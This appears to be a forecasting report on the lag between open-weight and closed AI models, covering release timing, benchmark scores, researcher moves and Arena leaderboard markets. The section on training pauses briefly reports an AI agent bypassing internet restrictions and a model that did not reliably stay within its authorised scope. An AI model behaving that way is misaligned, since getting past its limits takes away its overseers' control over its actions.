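The release dates of open-weight models also affect the measured gap. The lag grows by a day every day and usually drops only when a better open-weight model comes out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it grew from 64 days at release to 93 in early December.

The average lag over a period therefore has two parts:

average lag = average lag at release + average age of the leading open-weight model

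Two hypothetical developers have unpublished work that is always 150 days behind the closed frontier. One publishes a model every 30 days and the other every 120 days. Each new model is 150 days behind on release day, and the gap grows until the next release. Over a year, the first developer's latest published model averages 165 days behind and the second's averages 210, a 45-day difference due entirely to their release schedules.

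### How long an open-weight model leads

The dates in Epoch AI's May 2026 table are enough to calculate the age part. Each model below was an open record, meaning it scored higher on ECI than every earlier open-weight model.

| Open record | Release | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 57 |
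| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | – |

The mean interval is 65 days, so one might expect the leader to be 33 days old on an average day. It was actually 43 days old. A model that leads for *L* days has an average age of *L*/2 during that time, and there are *L* such days, so

average age = Σ*L*² ÷ (2 × Σ*L*) = 28,323 ÷ 654 ≈ 43 days

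Long waits count for more because more days fall within them. For the same reason, people who arrive at a bus stop at random wait longer, on average, than half the average interval between buses. Qwen3's 129-day wait makes up 39% of the period but contributes 59% of the total.

The result depends on which models are included and which edition of Epoch AI's table is used. Epoch leaves the access column blank for GLM-5.1, so filtering the table for open weights would drop it. In the May edition, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, missed a record by 0.2 points. Epoch published a later edition with a finding about GPT-4's long lead. In that edition, K2 Thinking scores 146.1 and Qwen3 scores 145.0, so K2 Thinking sets a record. The later edition also adds GLM-5.2, which set a record on 16 June 2026.

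| List of open records | Mean interval | Average age of leader |
|---|---|---|
| May edition | 65 days | 43 days |
| May edition without GLM-5.1 | 82 days | 46 days |
| Later edition, with K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 | 55 days | 34 days |

Dropping GLM-5.1 changes the mean interval a lot but the average age very little, because GLM-5.1 led for only 13 days. Dropping K2 Thinking changes the average age more, because K2 Thinking splits the longest wait. The average age is the better figure to track, though a near-tie can still move it by more than a week.

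Refitting the scores also changes the lag at release. In the later edition, GLM-5.1's score rose to 150.7, above GPT-5's, which Epoch AI fixes at 150, and GLM-5.1's lag at release fell from 243 days to 140.

Most open-weight releases don't set records, so counting announcements would make open-weight progress look much faster than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scored lower, as did Kimi K2.7 Code in June. Mistral AI's *Changelog* lists dozens of models since 2024, many of them small or built for speech or reading documents, but 331 days passed between the release of Mistral Large 3 and the release of Large 4's weights.

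Extending the list to late 2026 requires some guesswork. Epoch scores a model only once it has results on at least four benchmarks, so the newest releases can be missing from the index for a while. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out 141 days after GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, launched in July, almost certainly set a record in between, since it beat even Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks. If K3's weights came out in mid-July and no other record followed before November, the leader was 47 days old on average over those 141 days. One more record in mid-September, perhaps from GLM-5.3, would lower that average to 25 days.

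Faster releases alone can't shorten the lag much. Epoch's strict count gave an average lag of six months for January to late May 2026. The leading open-weight model was about 30 days old on average over that period, so even a new record every day would have shortened the lag by only about a month. The release schedule matters more on an index with short lags, such as the one Raschka used, where a month is almost half of K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

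For a question with a near deadline, the chance that a new open record will arrive in time is more useful. If records come at random every 55 days on average, the chance of at least one is 42% within 30 days and 81% within 90. Records have been somewhat more regular than random, so the chance is lower just after a record and higher when the leader is already two months old. A new open record may still fall short of parity with closed models.

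### How often the closed lead changes

The leading closed model is replaced about as often as the leading open one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the top model on ECI, in practice a closed one, has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024. The median time at the top was about seven weeks, compared with a median of about eight weeks between open records in either edition of Epoch's table. Less frequent releases therefore don't explain why open-weight developers are behind, and most of the lag already exists on release day.

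GPT-4 led for about a year, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Four months without a new closed leader would be unusual enough to suggest that closed developers were holding models back or had run into difficulty.

### Flagships without weights

An open-weight developer can also hold back its best model. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models but offers some of its largest, called Max, only through its API. At first, withholding them made little difference to the best open-weight score. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scores 144.2 in the later edition, slightly below the open-weight Qwen3 that Alibaba had released two months earlier. But by May 2026, Qwen3.7-Max was ahead, with 153.2 against 151.4 for Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model. GLM-5.2 still hadn't matched it four weeks later.

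If Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, the open record would have risen by almost two points, but the lag would have stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was the first closed model to outscore Kimi K2.6 and the first to outscore Qwen3.7-Max, so the lag on 19 May would have been 182 days either way. These scores are close enough that the order could easily change in the next edition.

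Meta's decision not to publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026, made more of a difference. The model scores 154.6, four points more than GLM-5.1, then the open leader. With open weights, Muse Spark would have reduced the score gap that day from 7.2 points to 3.3, and the lag from 141 days to 118.

CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), the downloadable version is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training because it will run outside Meta's controls. It came out 190 days after Muse Spark's original launch, when Meta already had stronger models called Muse Wonder, which it still offers only through its API. Muse Spark would have led the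 open models in April, but by October it was no longer clearly ahead. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85, though it did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

Meta may now be publishing its models one generation late, but a single case doesn't establish a schedule. For every developer that makes both open-weight and closed models, a forecaster can record how long each flagship stays closed and the difference in score between the developer's best API-only model and its best open-weight one. A widening difference at several companies would be evidence against parity, even if the total number of open releases kept rising.

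Developers sometimes also move from withholding weights to releasing them. Mistral offered Medium 3 without open weights in May 2025 but released Medium 3.5 with open weights in April 2026.

### Delays before the weights come out

Some developers now sell access to a model for a few weeks before they publish it.

| Model | API launch | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | none |
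| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

Each day between opening a model's API and publishing its weights adds a day to its lag at release. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days, and it would have been 52 if Moonshot had published the weights on the day it opened the API. Delays of two or three weeks are still small compared with a lag of six months, but delays of three months would add more to the lag than all the waiting between record-setting open models does now.

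The published weights also may not match the version that people tested first. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral improved the model after testing the preview with governments and companies. Moonshot instead limited K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing cybersecurity data from its training. Metro Libre reports that the final model solved 81% of the problems on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. A forecaster should wait for scores from the downloadable files, particularly for a question about hacking.

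In both October cases, the delay before the weights came out was at least predictable. When Moonshot launched the API, it said it planned to release the full weights by 4 November (The Tribune, *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; plans full model weights release*), and it released them on that date. Mistral promised the weights of Large 4 by the end of October and published them two days early, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

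Vaguer statements have been less reliable. In May 2025, Mistral hinted in its Medium 3 announcement that it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks and was excited to "open" it up (Willison, 2025). The next model named Large in Mistral's changelog came out almost seven months later. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reported that on 12 July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open model indefinitely for more safety tests, but the company published gpt-oss 24 days later. For questions on whether a developer will release weights, a promise with a date deserves much more trust than an undated one.

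### Stricter licences

Three developers have put new conditions on companies that want to sell access to their open-weight models.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Terms in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 3: Apache 2.0, with almost no conditions | Large 4: separate commercial licence to offer the model as a service |
| Moonshot | K2 Thinking: very large products must display the model's name | K3.1 Pro: also a separate agreement for hosts with revenue above $20 million a year |
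| Meta | Llama 4: separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Muse Spark Open: separate agreement for hosts with revenue above $20 million a year |

Mistral AI released Large 3 and three smaller models under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, so its terms changed within eleven months. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* interprets Meta's threshold as a way to attract developers while stopping rival cloud companies from profiting from Meta's research. It contrasts Meta's approach with that of DeepSeek, whose permissive licences let anyone host its models. Epoch also labels GLM-5.2 unrestricted, so the change isn't universal.

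Such conditions may indicate what the developer will do next. A company that needs to protect its API income might eventually stop publishing its best weights. But a licence that stops competitors from reselling a model removes one of the main reasons not to publish it. So far the evidence fits the second possibility somewhat better. Moonshot tightened its terms with K3 and still published K3.1 Pro, Mistral published Large 4, and Meta returned to publishing large models. A stricter licence should therefore lower a forecast only slightly, unless the same developer also withholds a flagship or lengthens its delays.

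Funding probably drives all three signs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the supply of open models depends entirely on economics. It expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money first, possibly in late 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. If that is right, a failed funding round would warn forecasters early. But investors are still funding some open-weight developers. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, a month before it published Large 4.

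Interconnects also predicts that powerful closed models will prompt safety scares and burdensome rules for open ones, but argues that bans would be impossible to enforce because another country could train and publish a similar model. Whether a new law justifies lowering a forecast therefore depends on which developers it covers.

### Closed models that stay private

Closed developers hold back models too. Epoch's table labels a few systems "Unreleased", such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026. That system has no ECI score in the table, so it can't affect the measured frontier.

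Anthropic's Mythos is an example of how much unreleased models might widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. Suppose Mythos was finished by mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suggest, and was already as capable as Fable 5, which scores 161.0 in Epoch's later edition. The best public model in mid-February was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 155.9, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.5, at 148.4. Kimi K2.5 therefore trailed the best public model by 7.5 points but would have trailed Mythos by 12.6. No public model reached 161 until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

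A company can also release a model but restrict some of its abilities. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to only a small group of testers. The answer to a question about cyber parity depends on whether the question compares open-weight models with the restricted version or the full one.

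In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers also interrupted training and, in one case, dropped a planned release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployment and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on the company's largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported another OpenAI pause in September. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

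### What a pause does to the gap

If closed developers stop releasing better models, open-weight developers can catch up with the best released models without improving any faster. They may not even need to train new models if they have finished ones waiting for release. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table below assumes that every closed developer stops releasing better models while open-weight scores, starting 8 points behind, keep rising at that rate.

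| Months into the pause | Score gap | Score gap without a pause | Time lag during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 7 months |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8 | 7 months |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 7 months |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | none |

The score gap shrinks steadily, but the time lag stays at seven months until the scores tie, then disappears. This is because open-weight models keep following the same path as closed models, seven months behind, until they reach the point where the closed models stopped. A forecaster who watches only the lag would get no warning of the tie. If open-weight models also stopped improving, the score gap would stay at 8 points and the lag would keep growing. After six months, the gap would still be 7 points smaller than if only closed models had kept improving.

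At 14 points a year, a two-week pause narrows the gap by only about half a point. A pause by one company may not do even that, because its rivals can still raise the frontier. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stop the frontier from advancing, since Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead by early December. The pauses so far are a weak reason to expect parity. An agreement among all the leading closed developers to pause for six months or more would be a very strong reason, at least for questions about released models.

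If a company pauses training, the effect on public scores may take months to appear, because the pause delays its later models. If it finishes a model but doesn't release it, the effect is immediate, but the company can reopen the gap in a day by releasing the model. Parity reached during such a pause would count for a leaderboard question that closed before the release, but it would be poor evidence that open-weight developers had become as capable as closed ones.

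A long pause might also slow open-weight developers, who would have no new closed models to distil or learn from. The table is based on them continuing to improve at 14 points a year, which is probably too optimistic for a pause of more than a few months.

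## Movement of researchers between laboratories

Developers can also learn from rivals by hiring their staff. Researchers know a lot that never appears in a paper, including which ideas failed. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that the most sought-after researchers earn so much partly because they know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A hire who knows which experiments to skip could be especially valuable to an open-weight developer with few chips.

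Departures might also be a useful leading indicator, though staff moves have so far predicted very little. An open-weight team that loses its leaders may finish its next model late, and if those leaders had argued for publishing the weights, the company may stop publishing them. Either way, the gap would widen some months after the news.

Researchers move from open-weight developers to closed ones as well as the other way, and closed developers tend to pay more. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI put junior research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold difference even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch doubts that movement in both directions gives developers with little compute much of a net advantage. An equal exchange could still favour open-weight developers slightly, because they publish more of their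 methods and so have fewer secrets to lose when researchers leave. However, The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research in which stars did best after moving to a higher-performing firm, and warns that hiring them to catch up is a gamble. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Ways of counting moves

| Measure | How to get it | Main weakness |
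|---|---|---|
| Authors who stay from one model to the next | Compare the name lists in successive technical reports | Lists can run to hundreds of names and often don't show who mattered |
| Confirmed departures and hires | Record statements by the person or the employer | The press mostly covers famous people |
| Net flow between open-weight and closed developers | Use online job profiles to subtract moves one way from moves the other way | Profiles are often incomplete, and some companies make both kinds of model |
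| Share of researchers trained or employed abroad | Look authors up in a publication database | Databases confuse people who share a name |

The first of these is unusually easy with DeepSeek, because its reports put a star beside each contributor who has left. The table below compares the lists of research and engineering contributors in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The destinations of those who left come from *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026).

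| Researcher | V3.2, December 2025 | V4, April 2026 | V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuli Luo | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Xiaomi, November 2025 |
| Chong Ruan | Starred | Starred | Not listed | A self-driving company, January 2026 |
| Bingxuan Wang | Listed | Starred | Not listed | Tencent, end of 2025 |
| Daya Guo | Listed | Starred | Not listed | ByteDance, April 2026 |
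| Guanting Chen | Listed | Listed | Starred | – |

The stars that mark departed researchers in DeepSeek's author lists can appear before their departures are reported. DeepSeek marked Ruan as gone in December, a month before he started his new job. But a star only marks someone who worked on the model that the list covers. Luo co-wrote all five of DeepSeek's early papers but never gets a star, because she is missing from the later lists. Forecasters therefore need to look for missing names as well as starred ones.

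TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) counted ten departures among nearly 300 research and engineering authors, about 3%. The share was higher among the 31 people who had worked on all five early papers, at least four of whom (13%) had left by then. Guo and Haowei Zhang, two of the R1 paper's first three authors, also left. This is a noticeable loss of experience over fifteen months but not a mass departure, and 冯 likewise considers turnover among core researchers fairly low.

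DeepSeek was also growing quickly. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*, its core team had about 150 people in early 2025, and its total staff had passed 300 by the release of V4. But a later round of about 150 vacancies included no research positions, so headcount alone doesn't show whether a company has replaced the researchers it lost.

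### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) is the most detailed study of an open-weight developer's staff. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five early papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that also records where authors work. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, most of them for just one year.

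The June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of 271, or 53.5%. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and how long they had spent in the United States didn't predict whether they stayed there.

Zegart and Johnston conclude from their Hoover study that the United States trains researchers who then leave. Their sample can't establish this because it includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's models, so it would leave out a student from Beijing who earned a doctorate at Stanford and joined OpenAI. Their figures are compatible with Epoch AI's claim that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. The study is better evidence that a leading open-weight developer can find most of its researchers in its own country. A fall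 in the number of researchers returning from abroad would therefore be a weak reason to expect DeepSeek to fall behind.

Some of the career histories also look wrong. The American institutions in the study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and Loyola University Medical Center. Zegart and Johnston count Bingxuan Wang among those who stayed in the United States, although he worked on DeepSeek's models until he left for Tencent. OpenAlex has probably merged the records of people who share a name, which happens easily with common Chinese names written in Latin letters. If so, the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55%.

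The update's count of the most persistent authors is also puzzling. It is again 31, now for people on all seven papers. A group limited to people on every paper can't gain members when more papers are added, and this one must have lost Luo, who isn't among V3.2's researchers. The update also gives the group's earlier median citation count as roughly 700, whereas the 2025 paper gave 501. Johnston and Zegart presumably changed how they counted or matched authors, so the unchanged 31 is poor evidence that nobody left.

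Citation counts don't help much either. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's 31 core authors had a higher median citation count than OpenAI's o1 system card authors (501 against 338), which the study treats as a sign of an experienced team. But this compares DeepSeek's core group with OpenAI's whole list, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

### Flows between companies

Job profiles cover far more people than author lists do. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identifies 1.2 million AI workers from about 460 million American job records by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords. Such a search can't separate the few people who have trained a frontier model from the many who use machine learning in ordinary products.

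*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) tracks AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. It finds that a company's position in the network of these moves helps predict its later market value, even after accounting for how many AI workers it employs. This is some evidence that talent flows matter, but market value doesn't measure model capability, and the data end before open-weight and closed language models were seriously competing. The study also builds separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, so it leaves out moves between America and China.

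*Pathways to AGI* (2026) comes closest to mapping moves between the main laboratories, and finds that OpenAI has been the origin and destination of more moves than any other organisation. Many of the best-known moves are between closed developers, so they cancel out in a net count for closed developers as a group. In June 2026, for example, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, to Anthropic within a week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

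Press tallies are the most timely source but the least reliable. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News that within a year nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed group, which develops its main models, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. A recruiter quoted by another Chinese outlet, Tech Planet, thought ByteDance's losses looked dramatic mainly because it employs so many AI staff. Forecasters would need to know the size of the Seed group to calculate a departure rate.

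Some reported departures never happened. In November 2026 an online publisher claimed that Zhou Hao, who runs post-training for Alibaba's Qwen models, had left. Alibaba denied it, threatened to sue, and said the article had got a character in his name wrong (TechNode, *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor*, 2026). It seems safest to count a move only after the person, an employer or a technical report has confirmed it.

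### What followed the best-known moves

If staff moves are a leading indicator of the capability gap between open-weight and closed models, the gap should narrow after an open-weight developer hires researchers and widen after researchers leave. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test.

| Move | Expected effect on the gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta hires from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, July 2025 | Narrower | A strong model after nine months, but without open weights |
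| Senior Google and OpenAI researchers join ByteDance and Tencent, 2025 | Narrower | No open record on ECI from either company up to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek loses Luo, Wang, Ruan and Guo, November 2025 to April 2026 | Wider | V4.1 Flash among the two leading open-weight models in late October |
| Alibaba loses the head of Qwen and several colleagues, March 2026 | Wider | Qwen3.7-Max outscores every open-weight model in May, but without open weights |

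Meta is the clearest case of hiring on a large scale. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta offered some researchers up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. The hiring was probably a valid sign that Meta would produce a much better model, since Muse Spark outscored every open-weight model when it came out. But it did not indicate that Meta, which had been the most prominent American publisher of open weights, would keep the model closed at first.

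Moves from America to China show a similar problem. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, took over ByteDance's Seed group in February 2025, and that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist that December. Both may well have strengthened their new employers, but the effect on parity depends on whether those companies publish the weights of their best models, which a count of moves doesn't capture. Some hires also leave quickly. One researcher who joined Tencent from Singapore in February 2026 had reportedly left within nine months.

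The departures from Alibaba seemed to threaten both the capability and the openness of its models. Junyang Lin had led Qwen and shaped its open-weight strategy. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* reports that the leads for coding and post-training were among those who followed him. The Korean outlet OhmyNews attributes his resignation to a plan to split the team into separate units for pre-training, post-training, text, images and speech. Alibaba's shares fell as much as 5.3% that day, but Business Standard's *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down* quotes analysts who expected little effect on its AI development.

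The analysts look right so far about capability. But Qwen3.7-Max came out only about two months later, so Lin's team had probably done much of the work. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights isn't good evidence of the effect of his absence either, since it had already withheld those of Qwen3-Max while he was in charge. After several reorganisations, Alibaba put another senior researcher, Dayiheng Liu, in charge of the Qwen models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Models developed mainly under Liu will be a better test.

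DeepSeek is the best counter-example to the idea that a team declines when key people leave. V4 itself is weak evidence either way. DeepSeek claimed that it outperformed its predecessors but put it three to six months behind the closed frontier, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt longer. The departed researchers starred in the V4 report had also worked on the model before they left. V4.1 Flash is better evidence, because Guo, Wang and Ruan aren't among its contributors and its base model performed about as well as V4 Pro's with perhaps a third of the compute. But it came out only five months after Guo left and could still use methods that the departed researchers had developed, so any damage may show up later.

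None of the four cases clearly went as expected, but four cases are too few to rule out an effect. Even four successes would have been modest evidence, since guessing by coin toss would get all four right one time in 16. The gap also moved too little to test the idea properly. Epoch AI put the average score gap at about 7 ECI points in October 2025 and at 8 in May 2026, a difference well within the estimates' uncertainty. The cases also overlap in time, so even a large change would have been hard to attribute to one company's staff.

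### Using staff moves in a forecast

A single resignation, even by a famous researcher, should hardly change a forecast of parity. High pay also doesn't reliably indicate how much a departure will hurt a laboratory. Epoch AI argues that when a model serves hundreds of millions of people, a slightly better researcher is worth much more money, so someone paid a hundred times as much may be far less than a hundred times as good.

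Tracking a fixed list of people would be more informative than counting headlines. A forecaster could choose 50 researchers at the leading open-weight and closed developers, including those who run training infrastructure and prepare data, and check every six months where they work. This would include moves that don't reach the news and handle round trips correctly. For example, Barret Zoph left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab and returned in January 2026, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. Counting headlines gives two moves, but the net flow over the whole period is zero. People who leave to start companies need a separate column because they may be lost to both groups of developers.

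Departures deserve more weight if several leaders of the same open-weight team leave within a few months and the company then misses a promised release or withholds its next flagship. A developer's ability to raise money to keep its staff may give an earlier warning. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek was seeking investment mainly to stop rivals with higher valuations from poaching its researchers. 冯 writes that news of departures became rare after the funding rounds began and employees received share options. Some people still left, as shown by the new stars beside names in the V4.1 Flash report, but an open-weight developer that can't raise enough to offer such options is at greater risk of losing its team.

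## Questions settled by a leaderboard

Most bets on which company has the best AI model depend on the text leaderboard on the Arena website. Polymarket and Kalshi both use it to settle their monthly markets, and most questions about open-weight models reaching the top are settled the same way. Some contracts are based on score and others on rank, some use a single check and others daily checks, and their rules for ties differ, so one contract can pay out while another doesn't, even with the same models and votes.

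### How votes become scores

Arena's scores come from blind votes by its visitors, who type the prompts themselves. Contrary Research counted over 3.5 million votes by September 2025. Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 uses 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of paired contests. It looks for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely. If one model scores *d* points more than another, voters should prefer it with probability

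*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In a copy of Arena's leaderboard dated 18 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a closed model, led with 1,526 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,487. With a 39-point lead, voters should prefer Carbon to K3 in about 56% of comparisons. A 100-point lead would raise that share to 64%.

The time lag on Arena is much longer than that small score gap suggests. The earliest closed model that now scores higher than K3 is Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added on 6 February 2026 (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Tunguz (2026) dates K3's release to 16 July, so K3 was 160 days behind at release and 285 days behind by 18 November. A small score gap can correspond to a long lag because top scores rise slowly. Carbon scores only about 25 points above a model from nine months earlier.

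Each score has a margin of error that depends mainly on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of vote share corresponds to about seven rating points, and the 95% margin on a vote share is about 98/√*n* percentage points after *n* votes. The margin on the score is therefore roughly 680/√*n*. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3,995 votes, this gives 11 points, and Arena's own figure is 10. To distinguish two models five points apart, Arena would need about 37,000 votes on each, which takes weeks or months to collect.

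### Rank and score

Because of these margins, Arena publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each score. The lower number in the range is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that the bottom of their margin is above the top of this model's. Kalshi's contracts call it Rank (UB), for upper bound. These are some of the entries for 18 November:

| Place by score | Model | Score | Votes | Range of ranks |
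|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 20 | Kimi K3 (open) | 1,487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 11–32 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |
| 28 | Best Z.ai model (open) | 1,482 ± 5 | 31,604 | 15–47 |
| 31 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi, open) | 1,480 ± 9 | 4,064 | 13–54 |

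Rank (UB) favours models with few votes. K3.1 Pro scores lower than K3 but ranks 9th to K3's 11th, only because its score is less certain. Xiaomi's model ranks ahead of Z.ai's for the same reason.

This rarely matters for first place, because the highest-scoring model always has rank 1 (no other model can be clearly better than it) and most contracts break ties in rank by score. It matters a great deal for questions about the top three or top ten. On 18 November, three models had a top-three score, but eight had a rank of 3 or better. A new open-weight model would have needed 1,511 points to tie for a top-three score, but could have had a top-three rank with 1,495 if its margin were as wide as K3.1 Pro's.

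Models have shared ranks before. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,451 points and Claude Opus 4.1 had 1,446, and both ranked first.

### Style control

People tend to vote for longer answers and for answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold type. Arena's style control adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, estimates how much these features sway voters, and removes their effect from the scores. If long answers win more often regardless of who writes them, the extra wins are attributed to length rather than to the model being scored. In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct for two other biases in votes from a new source, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

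The default table has style control on, but many contracts use the version without it. On 22 November, Carbon had 1,527 points on the default table and led Argon by 7. Two days later, it had 1,539 points without style control and led by 11, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). The leaders were in the same order on both tables, but the order might differ if a model had an unusually plain or showy style.

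### A 2025 market on open models in the top three

The best-known leaderboard question on open-weight models is probably Accrue's *Will an open-source AI model become Top 3 this year?*, which reproduces Polymarket's rules. It would resolve to yes if an open-source model had one of the three highest Arena scores, including ties, at any point up to the end of 2025.

These rules are generous to Yes. A model that reached third place for an afternoon would have counted, even if the next day's votes pushed it back to sixth. They also leave several things open:

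- The rules don't define the disputed term "open source".
- They don't specify whether style control should be on.
- They don't make clear whether "three highest" refers to models or to scores. If the top models have 1,450, 1,450, 1,448 and 1,447 points, the last one is the fourth model but has the third-highest score.

Struct, which publishes Polymarket trading records, lists the last trades at 99.9 cents for Yes. Traders evidently considered the question settled, but the record doesn't include the formal resolution or the name of the model that settled it. A Yes would fit the leaderboard's history. Tunguz, an investor, says open-weight and closed models were nearly level on Arena for almost a year after DeepSeek R1, before the closed models moved well ahead in 2026.

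The market was small, with 193 traders and about $48,000 in volume. It is weak evidence that open-weight models reached parity in 2025, because it only required an open-weight model to reach third place once on one leaderboard.

### Monthly markets on Polymarket and Kalshi

Far more money goes into markets on which company or model is first at the end of the month. Their rules differ from each other and have changed over time (all times are US Eastern):

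| Contract | What has to happen | When | If there is a tie | Style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, December 2025 | Company has the highest score | Noon on 31 December | Alphabetical order of companies | On |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Company has the best rank | Noon on 31 December | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order | Off |
| Kalshi TOPMODEL | Named model has the best Rank (UB) | 10 a.m. on the date | Score, then votes, then earlier release | Off in December 2026 |
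| Kalshi TOPAI | Company has the only model at rank 1 | 10 a.m. on any day before the date | Nobody wins | Not specified |

Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* broke ties alphabetically, so if an open-weight model had tied with Google's, DeepSeek or Alibaba would have won the market, while Moonshot, Mistral or Z.ai would have lost it. Google won outright. Trading volume did not predict the result, as traders exchanged $490,000 on Mistral, the largest sum in the group, and $147,000 on Google.

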